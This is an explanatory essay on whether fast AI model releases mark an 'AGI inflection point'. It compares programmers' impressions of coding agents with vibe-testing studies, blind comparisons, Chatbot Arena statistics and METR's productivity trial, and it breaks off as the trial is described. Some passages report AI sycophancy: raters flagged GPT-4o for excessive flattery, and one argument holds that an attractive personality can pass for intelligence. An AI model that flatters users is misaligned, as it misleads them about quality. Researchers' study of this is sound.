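# Do fast AI model releases mark an AGI inflection point? Judging capability jumps by experience and by measurement

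## What do people mean when they call a model release an AGI inflection point?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that is as capable as people across most mental work, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. Since late 2025, a number of experienced users, most of them programmers, have called particular AI releases an "inflection point", meaning a moment when the technology became abruptly and qualitatively better. Some people have gone further and said AGI has arrived. The phrase "AGI inflection point" combines the two ideas, and people can mean quite different things by it.

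The models discussed here are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The relevant ones are Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini models. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Many recent models are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The laboratories train them largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training strengthens whatever led to a good result.

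Most of the strong impressions concern coding agents, which are models that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. A coding agent depends on a harness, the software that gives the model tools, files and memory. Anthropic's harness is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. So a programmer who says Claude has improved is usually describing the model and harness together, and Anthropic may have changed either one.

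### How often new models appear

The gaps between releases have shortened. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts each laboratory's flagship text and reasoning models, treating versions launched on the same day as one release. Anthropic's average gap was 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026 up to mid-July. OpenAI's fell from 103 days to 52 to 35 over the same periods. This is one writer's count and depends on what counts as a flagship, but the release dates show a similar pattern. According to the tracking site endoflife.date, OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6.2 on 17 November 2026. That is nine further version numbers in fifteen months, or about one every 52 days. The site also lists new Claude models from Anthropic on five dates between 1 September and 9 November 2026.

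More frequent releases are weak evidence of faster progress. Segreto attributes part of the change in schedule to laboratories releasing smaller improvements when they are ready instead of saving everything for an annual flagship. The schedule still affects people's impressions, because when a major release comes every few weeks, almost any good week with an AI tool will fall shortly after one.

### November 2025

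The programmer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog on LLMs, has given the fullest account of these moments. On 4 January 2026, Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 "in November" felt like an inflection point. He meant that models get incrementally better in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", and many harder coding problems suddenly become solvable. OpenAI actually released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. That autumn, in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), he credited Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1's Codex variants.

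He had tried Claude Code before Opus 4.5 but had not made it his everyday tool, because he had to correct it so often that it did not clearly save him time. Opus 4.5 was the first model he had used in Claude Code for which "the default result was generally the right thing". In a May talk, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), he described the change as a move "from often-work to mostly-work".

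In the same talk, Willison names five models that successively held the title of "best" around that November (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, Opus 4.5), and he says the ranking depended "mostly on vibes". He also recalls that the change took a while to become clear. Many programmers first explored the new agents over the December holidays, when they had time to spare, and some of them overdid it. Willison had the models write a version of JavaScript in Python, which he later called buggy, slow and half-baked, and he has since quietly retired quite a few other projects from those weeks. The date people remember may therefore reflect when programmers had free time as well as when the models improved.

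Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, was more emphatic. In a statement that Willison reproduced on 26 February 2026, he said that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He allowed for "a number of asterisks", but insisted that the change in programming was not gradual, ordinary progress. The news site The Decoder reported his example in *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. He described a video-analysis dashboard in plain English, and an agent built it in 30 minutes, solving problems on its own. Three months earlier, he said, it would have taken him a weekend.

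Karpathy's words carried extra weight because he had been a sceptic about four months earlier. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that agents "just don't work". His view did change, but less than that quote suggests, because he was talking about an agent as something like an employee or intern one might hire. Willison noticed this at once, since he defined agents differently. Karpathy was already using agents in the looser sense every day, and in the same interview he called Claude and Codex "extremely impressive". He listed continual learning (remembering what one has told it) among the abilities agents lacked, and expected it would take about a decade to supply them all. In February he credited the change to higher quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity, and did not mention continual learning as a reason.

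Karpathy says his own working habits did change sharply. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% to agents in December. He still advised people to watch the models "like a hawk" because they made wrong assumptions, built on them without checking, and could produce 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, another programmer estimated that agents helped with 20% of his or her coding effort in August 2025 and about 60% by early 2026. That writer remembered two marked improvements, one in the summer and one around the New Year, while Karpathy remembered one.

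### Fable, games and an undecided case

Willison's second inflection point begins with Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but withheld from the public as too dangerous, because it could find security holes in software and work out how to exploit them. Claude Fable 5, a version with safeguards, followed on 9 June. Three days later it became unavailable because of US export controls, and Willison did not regain access until 1 July.

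After about five and a half hours with the model, Willison's first reaction in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* (2026) was that it was hard to find tasks it could not do, though he added that this was often so with current frontier models. The difference became clearer to him two days later, when a scrollbar appeared in a dialog box where it did not belong. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) recounts that he gave Fable a screenshot and one sentence of instruction, then walked away from the computer. Fable wrote test pages to reproduce the bug and opened them in his browsers. It devised its own way of taking screenshots of the window, altered the application to simulate the keypress that opens the dialog, and ran a small web server to collect measurements from the page. The fix was two lines long, and the session would have cost about $12 at full price.

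Based on such cases, he defined a Fable-class model as one that will find a solution by brute force if the user can state a goal and supply the right tools. Anthropic made a compatible claim at launch, saying that Fable 5's lead over its other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. But Fable wasn't solely responsible for the scrollbar fix. Partway through, a safeguard switched the session to an older model, Claude Opus, which found and verified the fix after Fable's tricks were already there for it to see. Similarly, a commenter in the launch-day thread *Claude Fable 5* on the forum Hacker News had just used Fable to package the Python language to run in a new environment, but noted that Opus or GPT-5.5 might have managed it too: "I've not tried the exact same sequence."

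Willison dates the third inflection point, in 3D modelling and games, to September and October 2026. He found that over about four months, frontier models became able to produce credible 3D models of almost anything. Games show the change best. In August he had Fable 5 build one about a raccoon heist, which looked like a game but played very poorly. A version from GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra was much better but dull after 90 seconds. In September he reassured a conference audience that designing something fun still needed a human. Then he asked Opus 5.5 to make a strategy game of his "a LOT more fun". It spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing, and he found the result deeply entertaining. It was the first model he had used that appeared to understand fun. The comparison is loose because the August games and the October one were different, and he does not mention giving an older model the same instruction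 and the same amount of time.

Willison is undecided about Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. He says it may be a fourth inflection point or "just another incremental improvement". In favour of an inflection point, he cites the model's taste, which he says almost exactly matches his own, and a large amount of work, including eight releases of two of his software projects in three weeks. Fable 5.2 had been on general release for only fifteen days when he wrote that. If it is an inflection point, he thinks the new thing is that Fable can build any software he can imagine and clearly describe.

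### The release that disappointed

Impressions can also err in the other direction, and the best-known case came three months before Willison's first inflection point. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many users were disappointed. Some of the anger had little to do with the model's ability. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) describes people who found GPT-5 colder than its predecessor GPT-4o, more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had botched parts of the rollout. Other complaints were about ChatGPT's new router, software that chooses which of several models answers each request. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports discontent among developers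 as well as among people who missed their old models.

In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, written soon after the launch, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that all this led people to underrate GPT-5. He grants that OpenAI overhyped the model and that it improved on its immediate predecessors much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. But he thinks people made the wrong comparison, because GPT-4o and the reasoning models o1 and o3 had already delivered much of the improvement over GPT-4. One commentator he quotes thought that o3 should have been called GPT-5.

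He also thought many people had judged GPT-5 by the wrong version. It was several models, and they had relied on the quick one, when the fair test was GPT-5-Thinking, which reasons at length. OpenAI had designed the release for efficiency, but critics assumed it had used vastly more computing power for little gain. Usage limits and a faulty router spoiled the first days after release, and the name "GPT-5" had raised expectations that "o4" would not have.

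The point about instalments seems right, and anyone can check it against the release dates. The point about versions reflects less well on OpenAI, which aimed the automatic mode at ordinary users. The parallel in Mowshowitz's title makes his argument useful beyond this launch. He says that when the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released r1 in January 2025, it was an ordinarily good model well behind the frontier, but observers panicked, partly because of a misleading story about its cost and partly because of its timing and novel style. If such things can make a good model look like a failure and an ordinary one look like a breakthrough, they could also have influenced the enthusiasm of November 2025.

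### Four claims in one phrase

In mathematics, an inflection point is where a curve changes from bending upwards to bending downwards, or the reverse. The second derivative, which measures the bend, changes sign there. An exponential curve, f(t) = a·e^(kt) with a and k positive, has the second derivative k²·a·e^(kt), which is positive everywhere, so the curve has no inflection point. It keeps getting steeper, and where it seems to "take off" depends on the scale of the axes.

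An S-shaped curve has an inflection point where its growth starts to slow. The standard logistic curve, f(t) = L/(1 + e^(−kt)), rises faster and faster until it reaches half of its ceiling L, then more and more slowly. If AI progress followed such a curve, its inflection point would be when progress began to slow down, which is close to the opposite of what enthusiasts mean by the term.

They are using the phrase loosely, as most people do, and in that loose use it covers at least four claims:

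1. A level jump: a one-off rise in capability larger than the earlier trend predicts. OpenAI suggested something of this kind when it wrote of GPT-5.6 Sol's "broader step change in capabilities".
2. A slope change: a lasting rise in the rate of improvement. The research group Epoch AI finds one in its combined benchmark scores and dates it to April 2024, well over a year before Willison or Karpathy felt anything sudden.
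3. A usefulness threshold crossed: the model becomes reliable enough that handing it a task starts to save the user time. This is what Willison described in January 2026, and his definition explicitly allows the improvement underneath to be incremental.
4. The arrival of AGI, which OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era" brings to mind.

An invented example shows how much these meanings can differ. Suppose a single score captured a model's ability, a certain programmer began to save time at a score of 105, and everyone agreed to call 120 AGI. Here are four possible histories of six releases each. In every one, something happens at the fourth release.

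| What happens at release 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a level jump | 90 | 92 | 94 | 99 | 101 | 103 |
| Only a slope change | 80 | 82 | 84 | 88 | 92 | 96 |
| Only a usefulness threshold crossed | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 |
| Only the arrival of AGI | 114 | 116 | 118 | 120 | 122 | 124 |

In the first row, the score jumps by five points once and then goes back to gaining two, but the programmer still has no use for the model. In the second, the gains double permanently, but the model still has no practical benefit. In the third, the programmer would correctly report that agents suddenly work, although the score rose by the usual two points. In the last, AGI arrives with an ordinary release, long after the model became useful.

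In practice, thresholds vary by user and task, and nobody has agreed on the 120. But the third row resembles what Willison described, and Karpathy's two statements fit together in the same way. Agents can have become good enough for his programming in December 2025 while the employee-like agent he had in mind in October remained years off. Jumps in usefulness may even grow as jumps in capability shrink. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator, Simeon, who thought this had happened with each jump from GPT-2 to GPT-5, because so many uses needed the last bit of reliability.

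The first two rows also show why it is so hard to judge a release in the week it launches. At release 4, both histories show a gain above the old trend, five points in one and four in the other. We can't tell which gain was a single jump and which was the start of a new pace until releases 5 and 6.

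## How do people judge a model by using it, and do blind tests agree?

Researchers were judging language models by using them well before the coding agents of late 2025. In March 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a report on an early version of GPT-4. They invented many of their own tasks, partly because a model trained on much of the internet may already have seen the standard benchmarks. They asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, and to explain how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They described this approach as closer to psychology than to ordinary machine-learning evaluation, and admitted it was subjective and informal. They still concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of AGI.

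Willison and Karpathy have worked in much the same way since. They think of a task, give it to the model and judge what comes back. This is a sensible way for someone to find out whether a model is useful to them, but it is less clear what anyone else should conclude.

### Vibe-testing

Users call it vibe-testing when they judge a model by trying their own prompts and applying their own criteria. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) studied the practice in *From Feelings to Metrics*, surveying 51 volunteers found through X, Reddit and similar sites. About half were AI specialists, nearly all the others had technical backgrounds, and 92% used AI tools every day. Of the 51, 82% had vibe-tested a model, and 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The group isn't representative of the general public, but it resembles the programmers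 who reported an inflection point.

The respondents mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared models' answers side by side. When asked what they looked for, 92% chose correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the answer fitted into their work. They thought benchmarks were worst at capturing style and how well answers fitted into their work.

The team also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and news articles. Each had to name specific models, describe at least one concrete test and give a qualitative judgement. Language models helped to extract and label the individual tests, and the researchers checked the results by hand. (They chose the two models for this job by vibe-testing, as a footnote admits.)

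Under the definition drawn from the survey and the reports, a vibe-tester adapts two things that a benchmark fixes in advance: what goes into the model and the criteria for judging what comes out. The tester might vary the input by changing, for example, the type of task, how much context to give and how much to leave vague. The criteria may include accuracy, tone, mental effort for the reader, reliability and trustworthiness.

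To find out whether this matters, Itzhak and colleagues automated the process. Their software turns a short description of a user, such as a novice Python student, into a profile of preferences. A language model then rewrites benchmark problems as that user might put them. Two models answer each rewritten problem, and the software runs their code. If only one answer is correct, it wins. If both or neither are correct, other language models compare the answers from the user's point of view, judging each pair twice with the order swapped. As a control, the researchers also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user.

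The following win rates are for GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model that anyone can download. The four users are invented.

| Simulated user | Original prompts | Personalised prompts | Control rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.93 |

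On the original prompts, the simulated beginner almost always preferred the weaker model, GPT-OSS-20B, to GPT-5.1. The researchers say this is because GPT-5.1 tended to give a concise solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote a long answer, as a tutor would. When the prompt made it clear that a beginner was asking, GPT-5.1 won 77% of the time. For the advanced developer, personalising the prompts reduced GPT-5.1's lead. Personalising made no difference to the beginner's preference between two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, so the effect also depends on the models.

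These numbers come from a narrow experiment. Each task was a single coding question with a single answer, and the judges were language models. By default, two of the three judges were GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B, the same models being compared. GPT-5.1 also wrote personalised prompts, although the trends were mostly similar when a Qwen model wrote them instead. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the judgements. They agreed closely with the language models on the original prompts, but their results on the personalised ones were inconclusive, so the 0.03 is better supported than the 0.77.

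Even with those reservations, the experiment helps explain how two competent testers could reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of models without either making a mistake. It also suggests that comparisons made several months apart can mislead, because people learn to write better prompts. A tester who gives more context now than in the summer may credit the new model with some improvement that came from the prompts.

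### What a model's name does to its rating

A vibe-tester also usually knows which model is answering, and has often read about it first. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much this matters. They gave each of 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each participant first saw a page with a model's name, release year and capability scores. A third saw an accurate page, a third read about a better model than the one they would get, and the rest read about a worse one. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate an image, write a job-application message and invent funny acronyms.

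Before using the model, people who expected a better one rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who expected a worse one. After three tasks, the gap was smaller but remained. The quality of people's work depended on which model they actually used, and the description made no significant difference.

The researchers also found that the quality of a participant's work did not predict whether their opinion of the model rose or fell. Two other things did, about equally well: whether the model had met expectations, and whether the participant had become more confident in working with it. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human raters, who agreed just as weakly with one another. Such noisy scores could hide a real link between quality and opinion, though they were good enough to tell the stronger models from the weaker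 ones.

In the experiment, people who had expected too much lowered their opinion of the model, and people who had expected too little raised it. Advance praise can therefore leave a model with a higher rating and still make it feel disappointing, and people's posts in launch week often describe how surprised they were. OpenAI had promoted GPT-5 heavily, which made disappointment more likely. However, the experiment covered a single session, so it cannot show whether the effect would last over weeks of use.

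Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, found a similar effect while studying energy labels. They offered people a choice between two chatbots, one with five stars for performance and one with three. Both were GPT-4o mini. In the group that also saw energy ratings, 68 people chose the energy-efficient three-star chatbot and 105 chose the five-star one. Those who chose the three-star chatbot reported lower satisfaction (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and lower quality (5.00 against 5.33), although they wrote prompts of similar number and length. Because participants chose their own chatbot, the two sets of users may already have differed, so this is weaker evidence than Morabito's study, which used random assignment.

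Replacing people with language models does not remove the problem. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judged texts with true, false or no labels. When a text falsely carried the judge's own name, its score for informativeness rose by 8 to 10 percentage points. This may be self-preference, but *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) raises the possibility that judges shown real product names could be responding to each model's reputation.

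### How blind votes become a ranking

The obvious remedy is a blind comparison, in which a person chooses between two outputs without knowing which model wrote which. The largest public version is Chatbot Arena, a website that began collecting votes in April 2023 and is described by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues in *Chatbot Arena* (2024). A visitor types any prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad, and only then sees the names. The organisers discard conversations that mention a model or company by name. By January 2024 they had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and they found that the crowd's votes agreed well with experts' votes.

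No visitor compares all 50 models, so the site needs a way to combine millions of separate choices. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each model gets a score, and the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

This is the same S-shaped function as the logistic curve above. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. Software finds the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, so the site can fix one model's score at zero and measure the others from there.

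OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that the company's human testers preferred the new model to GPT-4o in 63.2% of comparisons in one category and in about 57% in two others. The 63.2% corresponds to a score difference of 0.54, because 1 / (1 + e^(−0.54)) ≈ 0.63. If a later model led GPT-4.5 by the same margin, it would lead GPT-4o by 1.08, and the formula predicts that it would beat GPT-4o about 75% of the time.

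Leaderboards usually convert these scores to the Elo scale, which comes from chess. On that scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning about 91%. GPT-4.5's 63.2% corresponds to a lead of about 94 points. Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* quotes the podcaster Nathan Labenz, who made roughly this calculation and recalled that the original GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 only 70 to 30. That is a lead of about 147 points, though many people remember the change as enormous.

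Win rates like these look small partly because people ask many easy questions. When both models answer well, the better model has little advantage, and people vote based on taste. A modest win rate is therefore compatible with either a large improvement on hard tasks or no large improvement anywhere.

### GPT-4.5 against GPT-4

Karpathy ran the best-known small blind test just after GPT-4.5 came out. He had early access and thought the improvement resembled the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, in that everything was about 20% better but he couldn't point to a single leap. Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* noted that Karpathy considered the gains limited for a model with ten times the training compute. Karpathy posted answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five prompts on X, with a poll for each. He promised to reveal after eight hours which model wrote each answer, according to Kowatek's *Industry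 observers say GPT-4.5 is an “odd” model, question its price*.

*GPT-4.5* (2025), an article on Investing.com, gives the results:

| Prompt | Votes for GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 mocks GPT-4, which replies in kind | 56% |
| A stand-up routine criticising OpenAI | 43% |
| A new literary genre mixing cyberpunk, magic and ancient mythology | 35% |
| A nostalgic poem by a retired search engine | 35% |
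| The to-do list of a black hole with imposter syndrome | 36% |

The older model won four of the five, and GPT-4.5's average share was 41%. Karpathy was surprised, because he had found GPT-4.5 subtly better in tone, rhythm and creativity.

Some of his readers blamed the voters. The forecaster Peter Wildeford said that ranking models by their writing requires people to recognise good writing, and that many can't. The writer Nabeel Qureshi found the difference between the two poems stark and obvious. They could be right, as most voters on X are not literary critics. But Mowshowitz, who admired GPT-4.5's taste, agreed with the public on four of the five pairs. He preferred the older model three times, though he said both answers were bad in those cases. He also recognised that if "taste" comes to mean whatever people with taste prefer, no result could count against the readers' argument.

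A better objection is that the test was small. Karpathy showed one answer from each model to each of five prompts, all of which called for comic or fanciful writing. A large number of voters can establish fairly precisely what people thought of those ten texts, but five prompts can't represent everything a model does. The poll could not have detected better factual knowledge, for example, which was one of GPT-4.5's clearer improvements. OpenAI's own comparisons covered more kinds of question, but OpenAI was selling the model, and it compared GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, whereas Karpathy compared it with GPT-4.

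The poll is good evidence for the narrower claim that an expert with early access felt a difference across the board, but most people couldn't see it in the examples he chose or preferred the other model's answers. Karpathy drew a similar lesson, writing that he had turned to "vibe checks" for lack of good benchmarks, but now feared they were misleading because samples were small and there was "too much opportunity for confirmation bias". A year later, he declared that coding agents had begun to work in December. By then he had more evidence, including months of programming, but no blind test.

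### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

After the angry reception of GPT-5 in August 2025, an anonymous developer known as @flowersslop built a website where people could compare it with GPT-4o blind. According to VentureBeat, users chose 5, 10 or 20 rounds, picked the better of two answers in each, and learned at the end which model they had favoured. The site used the version of GPT-5 that answers without reasoning first. The developer instructed both models to give short, unformatted answers, saying it would otherwise be "too easy to see which one is which".

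The tool drew more than 213,000 views soon after its launch, but VentureBeat gives no overall vote count. It reports that among people who posted their results, a slight majority had preferred GPT-5 and a substantial share had preferred GPT-4o. This sample is self-selected twice, because people chose whether to take the test and then whether to post. Some who had loudly demanded GPT-4o's return and then voted for GPT-5 might well have kept quiet, while others may have enjoyed sharing the surprise.

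Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI laboratories, ran a more careful test at its own expense. It paid 490 vetted people to compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 850 conversations, with the models' names hidden and their order randomised. They wrote their own prompts on topics such as sensitive life advice, venting and casual chat. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the other 9% were ties.

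Surge describes the preference for GPT-4o as slight in one place and clear in another. "Slight" is more accurate. Excluding ties, GPT-4o won about 53% of some 770 comparisons, and if people had no preference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. Surge also restricted the test to the topics on which GPT-4o's admirers missed it most. GPT-5 might have done better on science, code or difficult reasoning, which Surge left out.

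Neither test shows that the people who complained had imagined the difference. An even split can hide strong preferences in both directions, and the evaluators' comments suggest that it did. One felt that GPT-4o had understood the vulnerability behind a prompt, while another found its praise unnecessary and preferred GPT-5's practical advice. To keep the test blind, the website's instructions also removed some of the warmth and expansiveness that people missed. And some of the most upset users had lost a companion they had talked to for months, a loss that a few unfamiliar exchanges could hardly measure. But the tests do weaken the idea that GPT-5 was obviously worse to talk to for people in general.

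### What blind voters reward

Hiding the models' names removes the effect of reputation, but people still vote for things other than ability, such as the appearance of the answers. The data company Scale AI runs a ranking based on users' side-by-side choices and publishes results with and without "style control", a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting. In the company's *SEAL Showdown* results from autumn 2025, the correction moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from joint first to twelfth and Claude Opus 4.1 from fourth to joint first.

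In the same results, the quick chat version of GPT-5 shared first place after the style correction, while the reasoning version ranked far below it. Users ranked the reasoning version highest at low effort and lowest at high effort, with or without the style correction. It didn't do clearly better on coding questions either. When Scale AI asked people to write prompts specifically to expose differences between models, GPT-5 lost most of its comparisons with every opponent except o4-mini. It won only 26% of those with Claude Opus 4.1, though each of these win rates is based on 55 to 84 votes.

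This complicates Mowshowitz's defence of GPT-5, that critics should have judged the reasoning version. He may have been right that it was more capable, but voters in a chat window liked it less, so someone who switched to it in August 2025 hoping for a more pleasant conversation could have been disappointed again. Scale AI acknowledges that OpenAI optimised this version for coding and agents, which the ranking hardly tests.

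Chatbot Arena has a similar limitation. In the data Chiang and colleagues published, prompts averaged about 95 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and conversations averaged 1.3 turns. Visitors choosing between short answers could not see whether a model would still make sensible decisions after several hours, or whether its code would hold up a month later. Those figures are old, but the limitation comes from the format. Willison's example of Fable tracking down a stray scrollbar would make little sense as a pair of short replies.

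None of these blind votes can confirm or refute what programmers said about November 2025, because the votes tested chat and the programmers were describing agents. To test their claim, researchers could give programmers the same harness for several weeks and switch the model behind it without telling them. Morabito and colleagues used essentially this method on three short tasks, so it is feasible, although experienced programmers might soon recognise a model by how it typically behaves.

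### Choosing which models to submit

A company can also improve its ranking by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) alleges that Chatbot Arena allowed a few favoured companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, to do this privately. Any score based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so if a company enters ten equally good versions, one will probably score above its true level. Publishing only that score makes the model look better than it is. In the paper's simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private versions of their own and found that this could bring an advantage even when the models were identical.

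A hundred points is slightly more than GPT-4.5's largest lead over GPT-4o across OpenAI's three categories. If the simulation is even roughly realistic, a new model could appear to improve by that much when its actual improvement is much smaller.

LMArena disputed the charge of favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any company could submit as many public and private versions as it liked, capacity permitting, and that large laboratories submitted more because they developed more. It also said that it had helped Cohere, a smaller AI company, to test nine unreleased models in early 2025. The study had grown out of Cohere's own experience with the leaderboard, as an extract on Willison's blog explains, so Cohere had an interest in the outcome. But equal access does not remove the statistical problem, because picking the best of several scores inflates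 the result whoever does it.

By early March 2025, Karpathy had reached a similar view. He thought labs were overfitting to Chatbot Arena, tuning their models to win its votes at the expense of more general improvement. He thought he was partly to blame for its popularity, but still called it roughly acceptable because there was nothing better.

### Rising standards

Voters' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only models that did not change during that period, so any change in the votes had to come from the people, their prompts or the website. For a given pair of models, the share of voters who said both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in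 all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

They explain this with a simple model. Call the quality of the two answers, as the voter sees it, q₁ and q₂, and the lowest quality the voter will accept r. The voter says "both are bad" when the better answer still falls short:

max(q₁, q₂) < r

The share of such votes can rise because voters have become harder to please, either because r has gone up or because they have become better at spotting flaws. It could also rise because people are asking harder questions. The public data contain no prompt text, so this can't be ruled out completely. But Chen and colleagues had labels for each prompt's difficulty and type, and the trend remained after they accounted for these. It also appeared when they followed individual voters, identified by internet address. People who arrived later were harsher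 from their first recorded vote.

People's preferences between models were much more stable. Throughout 2024, the stronger model in a pair won the same share of the votes that picked a winner. People are apparently better at comparing two answers than at applying a constant standard of "good enough".

As a result, people can miss a lot of progress. The researchers estimate that an average model on the site in August 2024 would have won about 78% of its comparisons with an average one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 Elo points. Yet the overall share of "both are bad" votes did not fall; it was 19.4% at the start and 20.6% at the end.

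If users' standards keep rising, a model that suddenly seems good enough must have improved faster than their expectations, which makes the enthusiasm of late 2025 more impressive. But people looking back will also judge older models by their new standard, which would make the improvement seem larger than it was at the time. This could be why Karpathy praised Claude and Codex in October 2025, then said four months later that coding agents had hardly worked before December. The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because he may have been thinking of different uses, and the votes are from chat and end well before either remark.

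### Can a pleasant personality pass for intelligence?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, argues that people's quick impressions of a model's intelligence are especially easy to manipulate, because a laboratory can give the model a more attractive personality (quoted in Willison, March 2025). He suspects that this explains most of the affection for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a more appealing manner than OpenAI's models. He says he was fooled too. Reports from OpenAI's Deep Research tool struck him as intelligent and dense with information until he learned to recognise the empty prose underneath.

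The GPT-5 tests give this some support. Surge AI's evaluators marked GPT-4o for excessive flattery or agreement in 9% of cases, against 2% for GPT-5, but still slightly preferred GPT-4o. They also praised its human-sounding phrases and emojis. A colder model may seem less capable than it is, which could have hurt GPT-5. But the test conversations were about personal matters, where warmth is part of a good reply, so a preference for GPT-4o doesn't show that evaluators thought it was more capable.

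The natural reply to Ruthenis is that a model's personality mainly distorts first impressions. People who try each new model on the same demanding work are much harder to fool, because charming prose can't fix a broken program or a wrong calculation. Ruthenis's own experience fits this, since the effect wore off after he had used Deep Research for a while.

By that standard, the reports of inflection points vary in quality. Willison judged Opus 4.5 through regular programming, and Karpathy's video dashboard either worked or didn't, so a charming manner could not have produced those results. Ruthenis's warning applies more directly to Fable 5.2, because part of Willison's evidence was that the model's taste almost exactly matched his own. That may be valuable to him, but someone with different taste might notice a much smaller improvement. His eight software releases are more solid evidence.

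Judgments based on long use can also be wrong, because the user still knows which model it is, the harness may change along with the model, and the user becomes more skilled over time. Someone can also correctly judge that a program works but misjudge how much time the model saved in writing it.

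## Can users tell how much a model helps them?

Karpathy could see that his video dashboard worked, but he built it only once, with an agent, so he could only estimate that it would otherwise have taken him a weekend. Every claim about time saved compares how long a task took with AI to how long it would have taken without it. Researchers can measure the average difference by giving people many tasks and allowing AI on some of them at random. They call this difference uplift, meaning how much faster or better people work with AI than without it.

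### The first METR trial

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial of this kind. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for accepting new work. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

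Each programmer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow any AI tools or forbid generative AI. Programmers could choose not to use AI even when it was allowed. When they did use it, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and logged their hours, including time spent on changes that reviewers requested. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden.

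It matters that the programmers listed the tasks before the draw. Other studies had counted lines of code or completed pieces of work, and AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, because people may write longer code or split a job into smaller parts. Here the researchers could compare the time that similar tasks took:
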